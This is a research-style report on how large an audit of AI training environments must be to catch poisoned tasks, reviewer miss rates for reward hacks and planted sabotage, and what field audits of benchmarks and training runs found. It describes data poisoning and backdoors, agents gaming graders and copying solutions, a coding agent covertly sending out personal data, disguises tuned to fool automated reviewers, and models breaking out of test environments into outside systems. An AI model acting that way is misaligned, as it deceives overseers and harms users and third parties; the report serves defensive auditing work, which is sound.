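For a given number of poisoned tasks, the share of tasks to review is almost the same in every column, because the chance of detection depends on the fraction sampled and not on the size of the set. For 200 poisoned tasks, the share is always about 1.5 percent.

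Because the share of tasks to review is constant, the number of reviews grows in proportion to the data. A developer who goes from 10,000 tasks to a million needs a hundred times as many reviews to keep the same chance of catching the poison, while the attacker still plants 200 tasks. At an hour per task, the work grows from about a month for one expert to about eight years.

If the developer instead always reviews 1,500 tasks, the audit gets weaker as the set grows. With 200 poisoned tasks, the audit is virtually certain to catch at least one in a set of 10,000, but the chance falls to 95 percent in a set of 100,000 and 26 percent in a set of a million.

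An audit would have taken little work in these experiments because the training sets were small. A random review of 58 rollouts would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 200 poisoned rollouts among the 4,000 used by Boisvert and colleagues. In a run by Pallakonda and colleagues with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples, 11 reviews would have given the same chance. *Pick Your Poison* had nine poisoned examples among 900 clean ones, which would have required about 256 reviews, or 28 percent of the set. If nine were still enough in a set of 100,000, the auditor would have to read about 28,300 tasks. The result with doubled clean data gives some reason to doubt that nine would be enough, but that study did not test this.

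A poisoned task does nothing until the model trains on it, so the relevant size is the number of tasks that training uses. Zarov and colleagues used 30,509 of the 2.2 million tasks listed for Avalon-M1. If a run like theirs picked tasks at random, an attacker who wanted 200 poisoned tasks in the run would have to plant about 14,400 in the list. An auditor would then need about 450 reviews, whether they came from the whole list or from the tasks the run used. The figure of 32,700 reviews is for an attacker who plants only 200 tasks in the whole list, of which the run would use about three.

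That advantage shrinks if an attacker can predict which tasks the run will choose. Developers often favour tasks of medium difficulty, so a supplier could deliver poisoned tasks at that level. The advantage disappears if the developer later trains on the rest of the list. A cautious auditor would assume that training uses all of an attacker's tasks, and count the lower figure as an extra margin of safety if the developer can show that the selection was random.

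For reinforcement learning environments, 200 poisoned samples is currently the best-supported number to plan for, because it comes from experiments on the same kind of training. The main experiments of Guo and colleagues all used 200 poisoned prompts, so they don't show how few would have been enough. A developer could plan for 200 and also calculate the detection probability at 50. In a set of 100,000 tasks, a random audit of 1,485 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one poisoned task if there are 200, but only about a 53 percent chance if there are 50.

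### Untested scales, behaviours and graders

None of these six studies trained a frontier model on a realistic mixture of environments. The largest model trained from scratch on poisoned data had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the main reinforcement learning tests had 14 billion. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model, Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Two selected poisoned examples among 200 clean ones gave a 72 percent success rate, while random pairs averaged 16 percent. The model's size did not protect it in this experiment, but the training set was tiny.

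The studies also disagree about how model size affects vulnerability. In the strongest version of the attack by Hu and colleagues, the success rate rose from 13 percent in the smallest model to 52 and then 93 percent in the larger ones, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. In the reinforcement learning attack, the success rate on mathematics tasks fell from 74 percent for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 67 percent for one with 7 billion and 64 percent for one with 14 billion. Souly and colleagues found no clear difference between model sizes. Extrapolating any of these results to a model many times larger would be guesswork.

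All six studies taught fairly simple behaviours, such as complying with a request, producing a fixed command or buying one product. Hu and colleagues worry more about a coding agent that writes subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits, and they leave open whether poison can teach this behaviour as durably. Teaching it might take more samples, because the model would have to learn a skill instead of a fixed response, but a model that already knows a lot about security flaws might need few. Guo and colleagues say their method works only for making a model comply with harmful requests. It also needs long instructions in the poisoned prompt, which should make those prompts easier for a reviewer to notice than prompts with the shorter triggers of other attacks.

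The studies all used triggers, so they don't show how many poisoned samples it takes to change a model's behaviour in general, which an auditor of training material would also want to know.

For an auditor of environments, the largest gap in these six studies is the lack of evidence about poisoned graders. Only one study tampered with a grader, and it did so after fine-tuning had already installed the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for leaking the credentials when the trigger was present. The backdoor already fired on more than 99 percent of triggered requests, and the extra training made it hardly more reliable. None of the six therefore shows how many tasks a poisoned grader would have to score to install a backdoor by itself. An attacker might need far fewer poisoned items, since one altered grader can reward the wrong behaviour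 in hundreds of tasks. The attack might also fail more often, because a grader can reinforce only what the model already does in some of its attempts, and a model may never try the behaviour that the attacker wants. This uncertainty is another reason to read every shared grader in full, since the auditor then doesn't need to estimate k.

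## Experiments on how often reviewers miss planted defects

If 200 of 100,000 tasks are poisoned, an audit of 1,485 tasks has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one only if reviewers recognise every poisoned task they read. Researchers measure reviewer sensitivity, s, the share of defects that reviewers catch, by giving them material with known defects and counting the misses. In the experiments closest to an audit of environments, language models judge rollouts for reward hacking. In others, people or models look for bugs in ordinary code. Psychologists have also long studied how people search for things that rarely appear.

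### Models judging rollouts

Miss rates for models that judge rollouts range from almost zero to about three quarters, depending mostly on the task. On short programming contest problems, *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a GPT-5 judge had one false positive and, as far as the researchers know, missed no cheating on unambiguous problems. They expected worse results on larger codebases.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models as judges on longer material. Its TRACE benchmark has 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 268 of which contain a reward hack. A language model wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it read one transcript at a time and 63 percent when it read several together.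 These are macro F1 scores, which combine performance on hacked and clean transcripts, so they aren't the share of hacks caught. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a clean transcript but caught very few of the hacks.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 items from six datasets, and the best reached an accuracy above 93 percent. But the four strongest models that judged all six datasets caught a smaller share of the hacks, by 25 to 28 percentage points, on the two datasets with long sessions of tool use. Those two look most like rollouts from a modern environment. They also differ from the rest in other ways, such as the kinds of hack they contain, so length and tool use may not be the whole cause.

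The best result on complex work comes from Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*. They allowed agents to cheat on research tasks with very high pass marks and confirmed 505 successful hacks. A panel of three models, which saw only the submitted code and the score, missed 33 of the hacks (6.5 percent) and flagged none of 102 honest submissions. The true miss rate may be higher, because a hack counted only if a second panel of language models confirmed it, which excludes any hack that both panels missed.

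Models do much worse when the agent completes the task and also does something harmful. Lù and colleagues tested judges on runs paired with the instruction for a related task, so that some actions became unwanted side effects (*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, 2026). The judge that caught the most, GPT-5.5, identified the mistake in 24.1 percent of 232 such runs. Pallakonda and colleagues trained an agent that leaks a user's credentials while doing the requested work. That leak is a side effect of this general kind, so 24 percent is more relevant than 93.5 percent to an auditor worried about that attack.

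A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it receives. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a model that read the task, the rollout and the outcome, but had no information about how the grader reached its score. The model missed 65 percent of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. A reviewer of rollouts should therefore read the grader's code as well.

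### Models and people reviewing code

Experiments on code review are the next best evidence about graders, because reward code is also code. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI agents hid an exploitable bug in real maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries. Other agents then reviewed and repaired the code, and the researchers reran the exploit to see whether it still worked. Of 1,088 valid attacks, 14.3 percent survived review by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 10.9 percent by Claude Opus 4.8 and 9.2 percent by OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

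The share of attacks that reviewers missed depended heavily on the kind of attack. When the attacker changed a single commit (one recorded set of edits) and had only a description of its task, at most 2.3 percent of attacks got past any one reviewer. When the attacker could also see the project's real fix, between 5 and 14 percent did, depending on the reviewer. When the attack was spread over a history of 50 to 199 real commits, between 17 and 24 percent did. To measure the effect of the extra material alone, Yang and colleagues tested Sonnet 5 on the same 143 attacks under two conditions. It caught 90 percent when shown only the relevant commits and 80 percent when shown the full history. A coding environment can contain a whole repository, so an auditor should expect a similar drop in detection.

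These reviewers had some advantages over someone auditing graders. They knew they were looking for memory errors in C and C++ code, and they could run the code. Sabotage in a grader may produce no crash or other obvious sign.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested models as general code reviewers on 584 code changes with known defects, which were natural rather than sabotage. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Two of the tested setups could not run code, which may explain part of the difference from *CyberDual*. Google's Gemini Code Assist wrote comments that were useful 78 percent of the time but found only 8.1 percent of the known defects. A developer who judged it by the usefulness of its comments would greatly overestimate s.

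The largest recent study of people is *Coding With "Enemy"*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. More than 100 developers each worked for about five hours with an AI coding agent that was secretly trying to sabotage the project, and 94 percent failed to detect it. A newsletter summary, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, reports that the developers built an online shop in Python while the agent tried to send personal data to an outside address. In 83 of the 88 sessions without a monitoring system, the malicious code ended up in the project. The summary also reports that most participants had some security background and 70 percent had more than three years of coding experience.

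This figure is weak evidence about what a careful auditor would catch, because the participants wanted to finish building a shop and many approved changes without reading them. It is better evidence about contractors who check their own AI-written tasks before a developer buys them, since those contractors also want to finish.

### Older experiments on human reviewers

The older studies, from 2021 to 2024, used weaker models and mostly shorter material, but some tested people whose job was to find the defect. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than the models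 of the time did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

This experiment is closer to an audit of environments than most, because the contractors also produced training data for ChatGPT. But each code sample was short and fit in one file, so a reviewer of a full environment has more places to look.

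McAleese and colleagues also examined ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When a second contractor rated such answers without help, 6 percent got a much lower rating. Among answers in which a model had pointed out a problem, the figure was 24 percent. The second group was selected for suspected problems, so the two numbers don't give a miss rate, but they show that a single approval left real problems in the data.

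Defects are also harder to catch in material optimised to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on a reward that stood for human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, with the rate of such mistakes rising by 24.1 percent on questions about long texts and 18.3 percent on programming problems. This happened even though nobody had trained the models to deceive. The finding applies most directly to rollouts, which come from a model trained in a similar way, and less to grader code written by a person. An auditor with an hour per task also has far more time than these participants did.

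### Rare targets

About half of the TRACE transcripts contain a reward hack, but in a training set with 200 poisoned tasks among 100,000, only one task in 500 is poisoned. Psychologists have found that people miss a target more often when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for targets in artificial baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. That article also cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in 10 percent of images or fewer. It gives miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists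 and 95 percent for baggage screeners at work. Those two rates reflect everything that makes the job difficult, so they don't show how much rarity contributes.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people look at fewer objects in each bag and declare it clear sooner when only 2 percent of bags contain a target than when half do. They also raise fewer false alarms, so rarity makes them more reluctant to report a threat as well as less thorough.

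Poisoned tasks would be at least as rare as the targets in these jobs. In North America, screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. An attack that poisons 200 of 100,000 tasks has a rate of two per 1,000, and one that poisons 50 has a rate of 0.5 per 1,000.

The low-prevalence effect may not carry over to training tasks at the same strength. Searching a picture takes seconds, while reviewing a task can take an hour and involves reading and reasoning. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect extends beyond still images, since drivers also overlook road hazards more often when they are rare, but driving is no closer to reading a grader than searching a picture is. Natural defects are also common in training tasks, so a reviewer will keep finding flaws and may stay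 alert to them. After hundreds of innocent flaws, however, the reviewer may still become reluctant to call any flaw sabotage, and the audit depends on that judgement.

Models may behave differently from human reviewers. Deshpande and colleagues varied the share of honest transcripts in a group from 25 to 90 percent, and models got better at naming the type of hack as hacks became rarer. But the experiment measured how well models classified hacks, not how many they noticed, and even its lowest hack rate, one transcript in ten, is fifty times the rate in the 200-task attack.

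### What the miss rates do to an audit

Halving s doubles the number of reviews an auditor needs, according to the detection formula. The table applies several measured rates to a set of 100,000 tasks and a 95 percent target, and assumes that reviewers miss poisoned tasks independently.

| Source of the rate | Sensitivity (s) | Reviews for 200 poisoned tasks | Reviews for 50 poisoned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
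| Model panel on hacked research tasks (Huang and colleagues) | 93.5% | 1,590 | 6,220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on planted bugs (Yang and colleagues) | 85% | 1,750 | 6,840 |
| Best models on known defects in code changes (*CR-Bench-v2*) | about 33% | 4,460 | 17,400 |
| Best model on harmful side effects (Lù and colleagues) | 24.1% | 6,170 | 24,100 |
| Gemini Code Assist on known defects (*CR-Bench-v2*) | 8.1% | 18,400 | 71,800 |
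| Developers working with a sabotaging agent (*Coding With "Enemy"*) | 6% | 24,800 | 96,900 |

None of these rates comes from an audit of a poisoned environment, so the table shows a range of possibilities. A developer that has not tested its reviewers could need from 1,600 to 25,000 reviews to catch the same 200-task attack.

A second reader is an obvious way to raise s. If two reviewers miss things independently, a poisoned task escapes both with probability (1 − s)², so together they recognise it with probability

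1 − (1 − s)²

Two reviewers who each catch half the poisons catch 75 percent together, and two who each catch a quarter catch 44 percent.

But a second reading costs as much as reading a new task. Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 reviews of 100,000 tasks, and each reviewer catches half the poisons they read. Reading 3,000 tasks once gives a 95 percent chance of catching an attack with 200 poisoned tasks, while reading 1,500 tasks twice gives 90 percent. The second reader spends some effort on poisons the first has already caught, so when a poison is spread across many tasks, it is better to read new ones. Second readings are worth more once every item has been read once, as may happen with shared graders or the most sensitive environments.

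### Misses that reviewers share

The table and the two-reader formula both assume independent misses. Suppose instead that the attacker uses the same disguise on every poisoned task, and there is a probability q that this disguise fools every reviewer. If it does, no amount of reading will find the poison. If it doesn't, the usual formula applies, with s now the sensitivity to disguises that can be seen through. The detection probability becomes

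p = (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − fs)^k]

The part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so p can't exceed 1 − q. If there is a 50 percent chance that the disguise fools everyone, the chance of detection can't exceed 50 percent, however large the sample.

Two teams that each catch half of all poisons on average can have different chances of detecting a poison in an audit. In the first team, each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of recognising each poisoned task. In the second, every reviewer misses the same half of disguises and recognises the rest. If 200 of 100,000 tasks are poisoned, the first team has a 77 percent chance of detection after 1,485 reviews, and the second has a 47 percent chance. After 3,000 reviews, the first team reaches 95 percent and the second 50 percent, which is the most it could reach even by reading all 100,000 tasks.

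Researchers can't distinguish the two teams from an average miss rate alone. They have to give the same items to several reviewers, as Yang and colleagues did. All three of their reviewers missed 28 of the 1,088 attacks. If their misses had been independent, multiplying their miss rates for each kind of attack would predict about four. A reviewer from a second company also caught only about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer had missed, compared with the 85 to 91 percent that the reviewers caught overall.

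Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By a standard formula, m judges with correlation ρ provide as much statistical information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to 10/2.89, or about 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Better models might therefore raise s and q together.

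Agreement between judges can hide these errors. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two models judged whether an agent had hacked its reward, and they agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. Humans then labeled some cases chosen for their difficulty. The two models agreed with each other on 23 of these, but the human label matched theirs on only 18. If the human labels were right, both models were wrong on the other five. Shared errors are probably much rarer in ordinary runs than in this difficult sample.

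An attacker can also raise q on purpose. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test an automated reviewer cheaply and as often as it likes. A supplier that knows which model a developer uses could try disguises until one passes, then use it throughout. The developer therefore has good reason to keep its choice of reviewer private and to change it between deliveries.

Human and model reviewers may miss different defects, which would make a mixed team better than a larger team of either kind. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an experiment that tested whether an audit could identify three models built to commit sabotage. The automated auditor identified one on its own. A person caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Three models are too few to estimate a miss rate, and the person relied on the automated scores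 to choose what to read.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling reviewers what to look for is the easiest remedy, and some evidence suggests it works. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) asked developers to review a code change with a planted security flaw, then let them look again. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), which reviews this work, developers often missed the flaw, though it was well known and easy to detect, but a significant share of those who had missed it could find it once they knew one was there.

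A developer can tell reviewers to look for sabotage as well as quality, but can't tell them that a particular task contains a poison, since most don't. *Less is More* (2022) tested whether checklists help developers find two planted vulnerabilities. The 2022 review concludes more generally from that experiment that a reviewer's attitude affects what they find. The POSEIDON auditors were looking for scientific errors, and may have been much less likely to notice a deliberate poison.

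*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) used a similar two-stage test with backdoored model code. Practitioners first read four files without any warning, then had five more minutes after learning that a backdoor might be present. The researchers caution that they had too few participants to draw broad conclusions. They also gave participants the files, whereas an auditor first has to find the right file in a large environment.

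As another remedy, the developer can mix tasks with known flaws into the reviewers' work without telling them which ones are planted. Baggage screening researchers hoped that such items would counter the rare-target effect by making targets more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) treat the effect as a shift in how much evidence people require before they report a target,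 which would explain why feedback might help.

At a price developers would pay, test items are unlikely to stop reviewers from missing a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. Adding 30 flawed tasks to an audit of 1,500 raises the share of flawed tasks to about 2 percent. In baggage-screening experiments, people missed a larger share of targets at that level than at 50 percent. Reaching 50 percent would double the size of the audit.

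Tests with planted flaws are much more useful for measuring s. If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted flaws, the estimate of s is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 28 to 54 percent. If 200 of 100,000 tasks are poisoned, the developer would need between 2,800 and 5,400 reviews for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. That range is far narrower than the one in the table, and the developer should plan for the higher number. The estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and an attacker may write better disguises than the developer's staff. The developer also has to remove every test item before training. *CR-Bench-v2* recommends the same kind of check for model reviewers, and *Veritas* (2026) describes one for an automated auditor of graders. The researchers ran that auditor on a grader written to be correct and on another with a planted defect.

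Running code can settle questions that reading it leaves open. *Veritas* tests graders by submitting wrong answers, and a grader that accepts one has a flaw. The auditor still has to think of a wrong answer that the grader will accept, and a successful test doesn't show whether the flaw was deliberate. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers tended to miss attacks when they didn't read the planted lines or run the changed code. Running the project's own tests didn't help, and tests written by a hostile supplier would be an even weaker check.

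Showing a model several rollouts at once also raised its score in the TRACE experiment, even though each rollout had a different scenario. An auditor could therefore get this benefit from a random sample of rollouts, without needing many attempts at the same task.

Giving people a model's review to work from has had mixed results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of code with planted quality problems. Those who started from a model's review found no more high-severity problems than those who started without one. But McAleese and colleagues found that contractors with a model's help wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone.

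Reviewers sometimes accept malicious code even after a warning. In one condition of *Coding With "Enemy"*, a second model watched the coding agent and warned the developer about suspicious code. It flagged the sabotage in 16 of 19 sessions, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, but in nine of those 16 the developer still accepted the code. In six of the nine, the developer had barely looked at it. Nine percent of participants preferred a monitor that just raises a flag, while 70 percent wanted one that proposes a fix and waits for approval. An AI developer that uses automatic warnings in an audit could keep each flagged task out of training until a reviewer has written down why it is safe.

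## What audits of real environments and training runs have found

Researchers can count the flaws an audit missed when they planted the flaws themselves, but nobody knows how many flaws a real set of environments contains. Field audits therefore report only the flaws that someone found. The reported rates range from under 1 percent to nearly 60 percent, largely because the auditors counted different things.

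### Coding tasks that accept wrong patches

Rajan measured how often the tests in coding tasks accept a wrong patch, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. For each task, an attacking model saw the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the patches, compared those that passed with the reference solution on a range of inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any of them behaved differently.

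With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 percent) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8 percent of tasks were hackable over three runs, and 35 of the 49 were hackable in at least one run. The tests were the same each time, so a hackability rate means little without the attacker's name. The rate also goes out of date, because a later model may hack tasks that an earlier one did not.

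A patch that differs from the reference can still be correct. Counting only patches that differ on an input described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2 percent for the weaker attacker and 21.8 percent for the stronger one. The attackers also saw part of the reference solution, which a model in training wouldn't see, and withholding it cut the stronger attacker's rate from 57.8 to 32.0 percent. The 49 tasks are not a random sample, because they come from the start of the dataset and cover only two of its 12 projects.

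An auditor who counts every passing "cheat" as a flaw in the tests, without comparing it with the reference, will report too many flaws, because some of these patches are correct fixes. Sonnet 4 seemed to hack 14 tasks, but on three of them its passing patches were the correct fix. When Rajan withheld the reference from Sonnet 5.5, 31 percent of the passing patches it offered as cheats were also the correct fix.

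Rajan also ran one round of attacks on newer benchmarks, again with Sonnet 5.5. The model hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests command-line work. It hacked 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science, where graders check scientific results.

The science graders looked weaker under another method. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted them for grading. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table whose key entries weren't numbers. The attacking model had hacked none of these five tasks, because it looked for shortcuts to a passing answer, not for values the grader never checks.

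### Wrong work that earned a reward

A weak test does no harm in training until a model exploits it. To see how often that happens, Rajan examined 873 rollouts, one per task, from 12 code repositories. They came from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, the open coding model whose data also included the login patch described earlier. In 530 rollouts (60.7 percent), the rewarded patch behaved differently from the reference on some input, and in 169 (19.4 percent) it did so on an input that the bug report describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9 percent of all 873), 91 to be harmless (such as differences in formatting), and 18 to be unclear.

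The 6.9 percent comes from model reviewers only. Sonnet 5.5, which didn't see the earlier verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes judged wrong and marked 32 others as wrong. The rate is 6.4 percent if both reviewers have to agree and 10.5 percent if either is enough. Models from the same company also wrote the test inputs, so all the models may have missed the same kinds of error.

The same method found wrong fixes in 5.4 percent of 485 rollouts from the R2E-Gym training set and 2.3 percent of 384 rollouts from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. For two of the nine wrong fixes in the Nvidia set, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same code change, so a patch that ignored the bug earned full reward.

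At rates like these, a small audit is likely to find a problem. If 6.9 percent of rollouts contain a wrong fix, a random sample of 42 has a 95 percent chance of including one. At 2.3 percent, the same chance requires a sample of about 129.

The defect rate an audit finds can depend heavily on its rule for counting defects. Rajan compared 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches by leading models with the reference, and 542 gave a different answer on something the instructions required. Two model reviewers both called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9 percent of all the patches. Rajan reports that TestJack, another audit tool, rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models, attempts and rules, so both figures could be correct. A developer that compares suppliers by defect rate needs to apply the same rule to all of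 them.

### Expert review of scientific tasks

The POSEIDON audit used human experts instead of models. Zhang and colleagues report that 573 of the 600 sampled items (95.5 percent) met every criterion. The other 27 failed at least one or could not be verified, but the researchers don't give separate counts. If the rate holds for all 97,659 items, about 4,400 would fail or be unverifiable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3,000 to 6,300.

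The 4.5 percent looks far better than the rates for coding tasks, but the POSEIDON check on graders was easier to pass. It used as few as two wrong answers per task, whereas Rajan's attackers searched for one that the grader would accept. The pipeline had also repaired 49.4 percent of the items that failed its automatic check the first time, so the audit measured the faults that remained after a model had removed those it could recognise.

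### Checks during a training run

Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training Avalon-M1 and throughout the run. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across the 147 environments. Scripts checked for events that should be impossible, such as an environment accepting a result after the task had ended. They also counted sessions lost to crashes and searched the model's commands for suspicious acts, such as reading the grader's files. By the end of the run, the researchers had merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

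Leakage was the most common problem. In 60 environments the model could see some form of the reference, often in the feedback on a failed attempt. The researchers also fixed wrong grading or broken tasks in 34 environments, and in 16 environments a constant answer could earn much of the score. One task asked the model to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. An interpreter that printed "error" every time earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

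After a repair, agents often found another way to cheat. When the researchers removed the solutions from the code history in one set of tasks, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

Many kinds of fault showed up in rollouts before anyone noticed them in the code. Zarov and colleagues call the model in training the most thorough auditor. This seems right for loopholes that raise the score, since the model makes thousands of attempts and the reward steers it toward those loopholes.

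The researchers searched for anomalies rather than auditing at random. Their scripts covered every session in a round, but they rebuilt only the three best submissions per environment, which is at most 441 per round, or between 0.4 and 4.4 percent of the sessions. These checks would find little evidence of a poison that hardly disturbs the scores, like that of Guo and colleagues. The stated threat model covers a model that exploits whatever the environment exposes, but not a builder who tampers with the environment on purpose.

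### Benchmarks that failed a second audit

Benchmarks are used to test models, not to train them, and experts have usually checked them more carefully than a developer could check a large training set. Even so, later audits have overturned several approvals.

SWE-bench Verified came from an audit. In 2024 OpenAI had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and kept 500. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a re-audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). Most of the 82 had tests that required details of the solution that were not in the bug report, such as the name of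 a function.

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4 percent flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362. But the 82 flawed problems make up at least 16.4 percent of the full set, even though three experts had examined each problem in it.

The choice of problems also determined which flaws the engineers would find. A model fails when the tests reject correct work, so a sample of failures contains many tests that are too strict. Tests that accept wrong work are more likely to appear in tasks that models pass. In Rajan's first run, Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28 tasks. Across 134 public submissions, models solved those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Rajan attributes most of that gap to those tasks being passable at all, with only a modest extra effect from weak tests. Still, an auditor worried that a grader rewards harmful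 work should sample tasks that models pass as well as tasks they fail.

In its 2026 re-audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who made the final judgement on their reports counted 200 as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews led to a count of 249 (34.1 percent). Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit provides little evidence about flaws the filter missed.

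The agents and engineers differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. A developer that relies on agents to audit graders may therefore undercount tests that let bad work earn a reward.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which were available in the workspace.

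According to Rajan, the maintainers then repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and hacked 23. One of the patches added a security option that rejects only the two inputs used in the tests.

Automatic repair can also fail. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9 percent of the tests that a model wrote to close loopholes rejected the reference solution. In one run, a model judge reported that seven hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

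FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI, allows a direct comparison between a random check and a full one. When Epoch announced the benchmark in 2024, it reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 5 percent of problems. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* dates to 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to the website systems-analysis.ru.

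Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 5 and 42 percent. If 42 percent of problems had errors and the 2026 reviewers missed none, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one problem with an error only about three times in 10,000. The 2026 review may have counted smaller errors, and the collection grew after 2024. But if the two reviews counted the same things in similar problems, the 2024 reviewers recognised only about one error in eight. Random selection prevents bias in the choice of problems, but the estimate will still be too low if reviewers miss errors.

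### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Some of the most serious problems are much rarer than bad tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

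These were tests of the models' hacking ability, not training runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, gave them access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. If each incident is counted as one run, the chance for 1,000 runs falls to 2 percent and the number needed for 95 percent rises to about 89,000. A 95 percent chance of finding all three incidents would have required reading about 137,000 runs, or 97 percent of the total, because two of the incidents were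 single runs.

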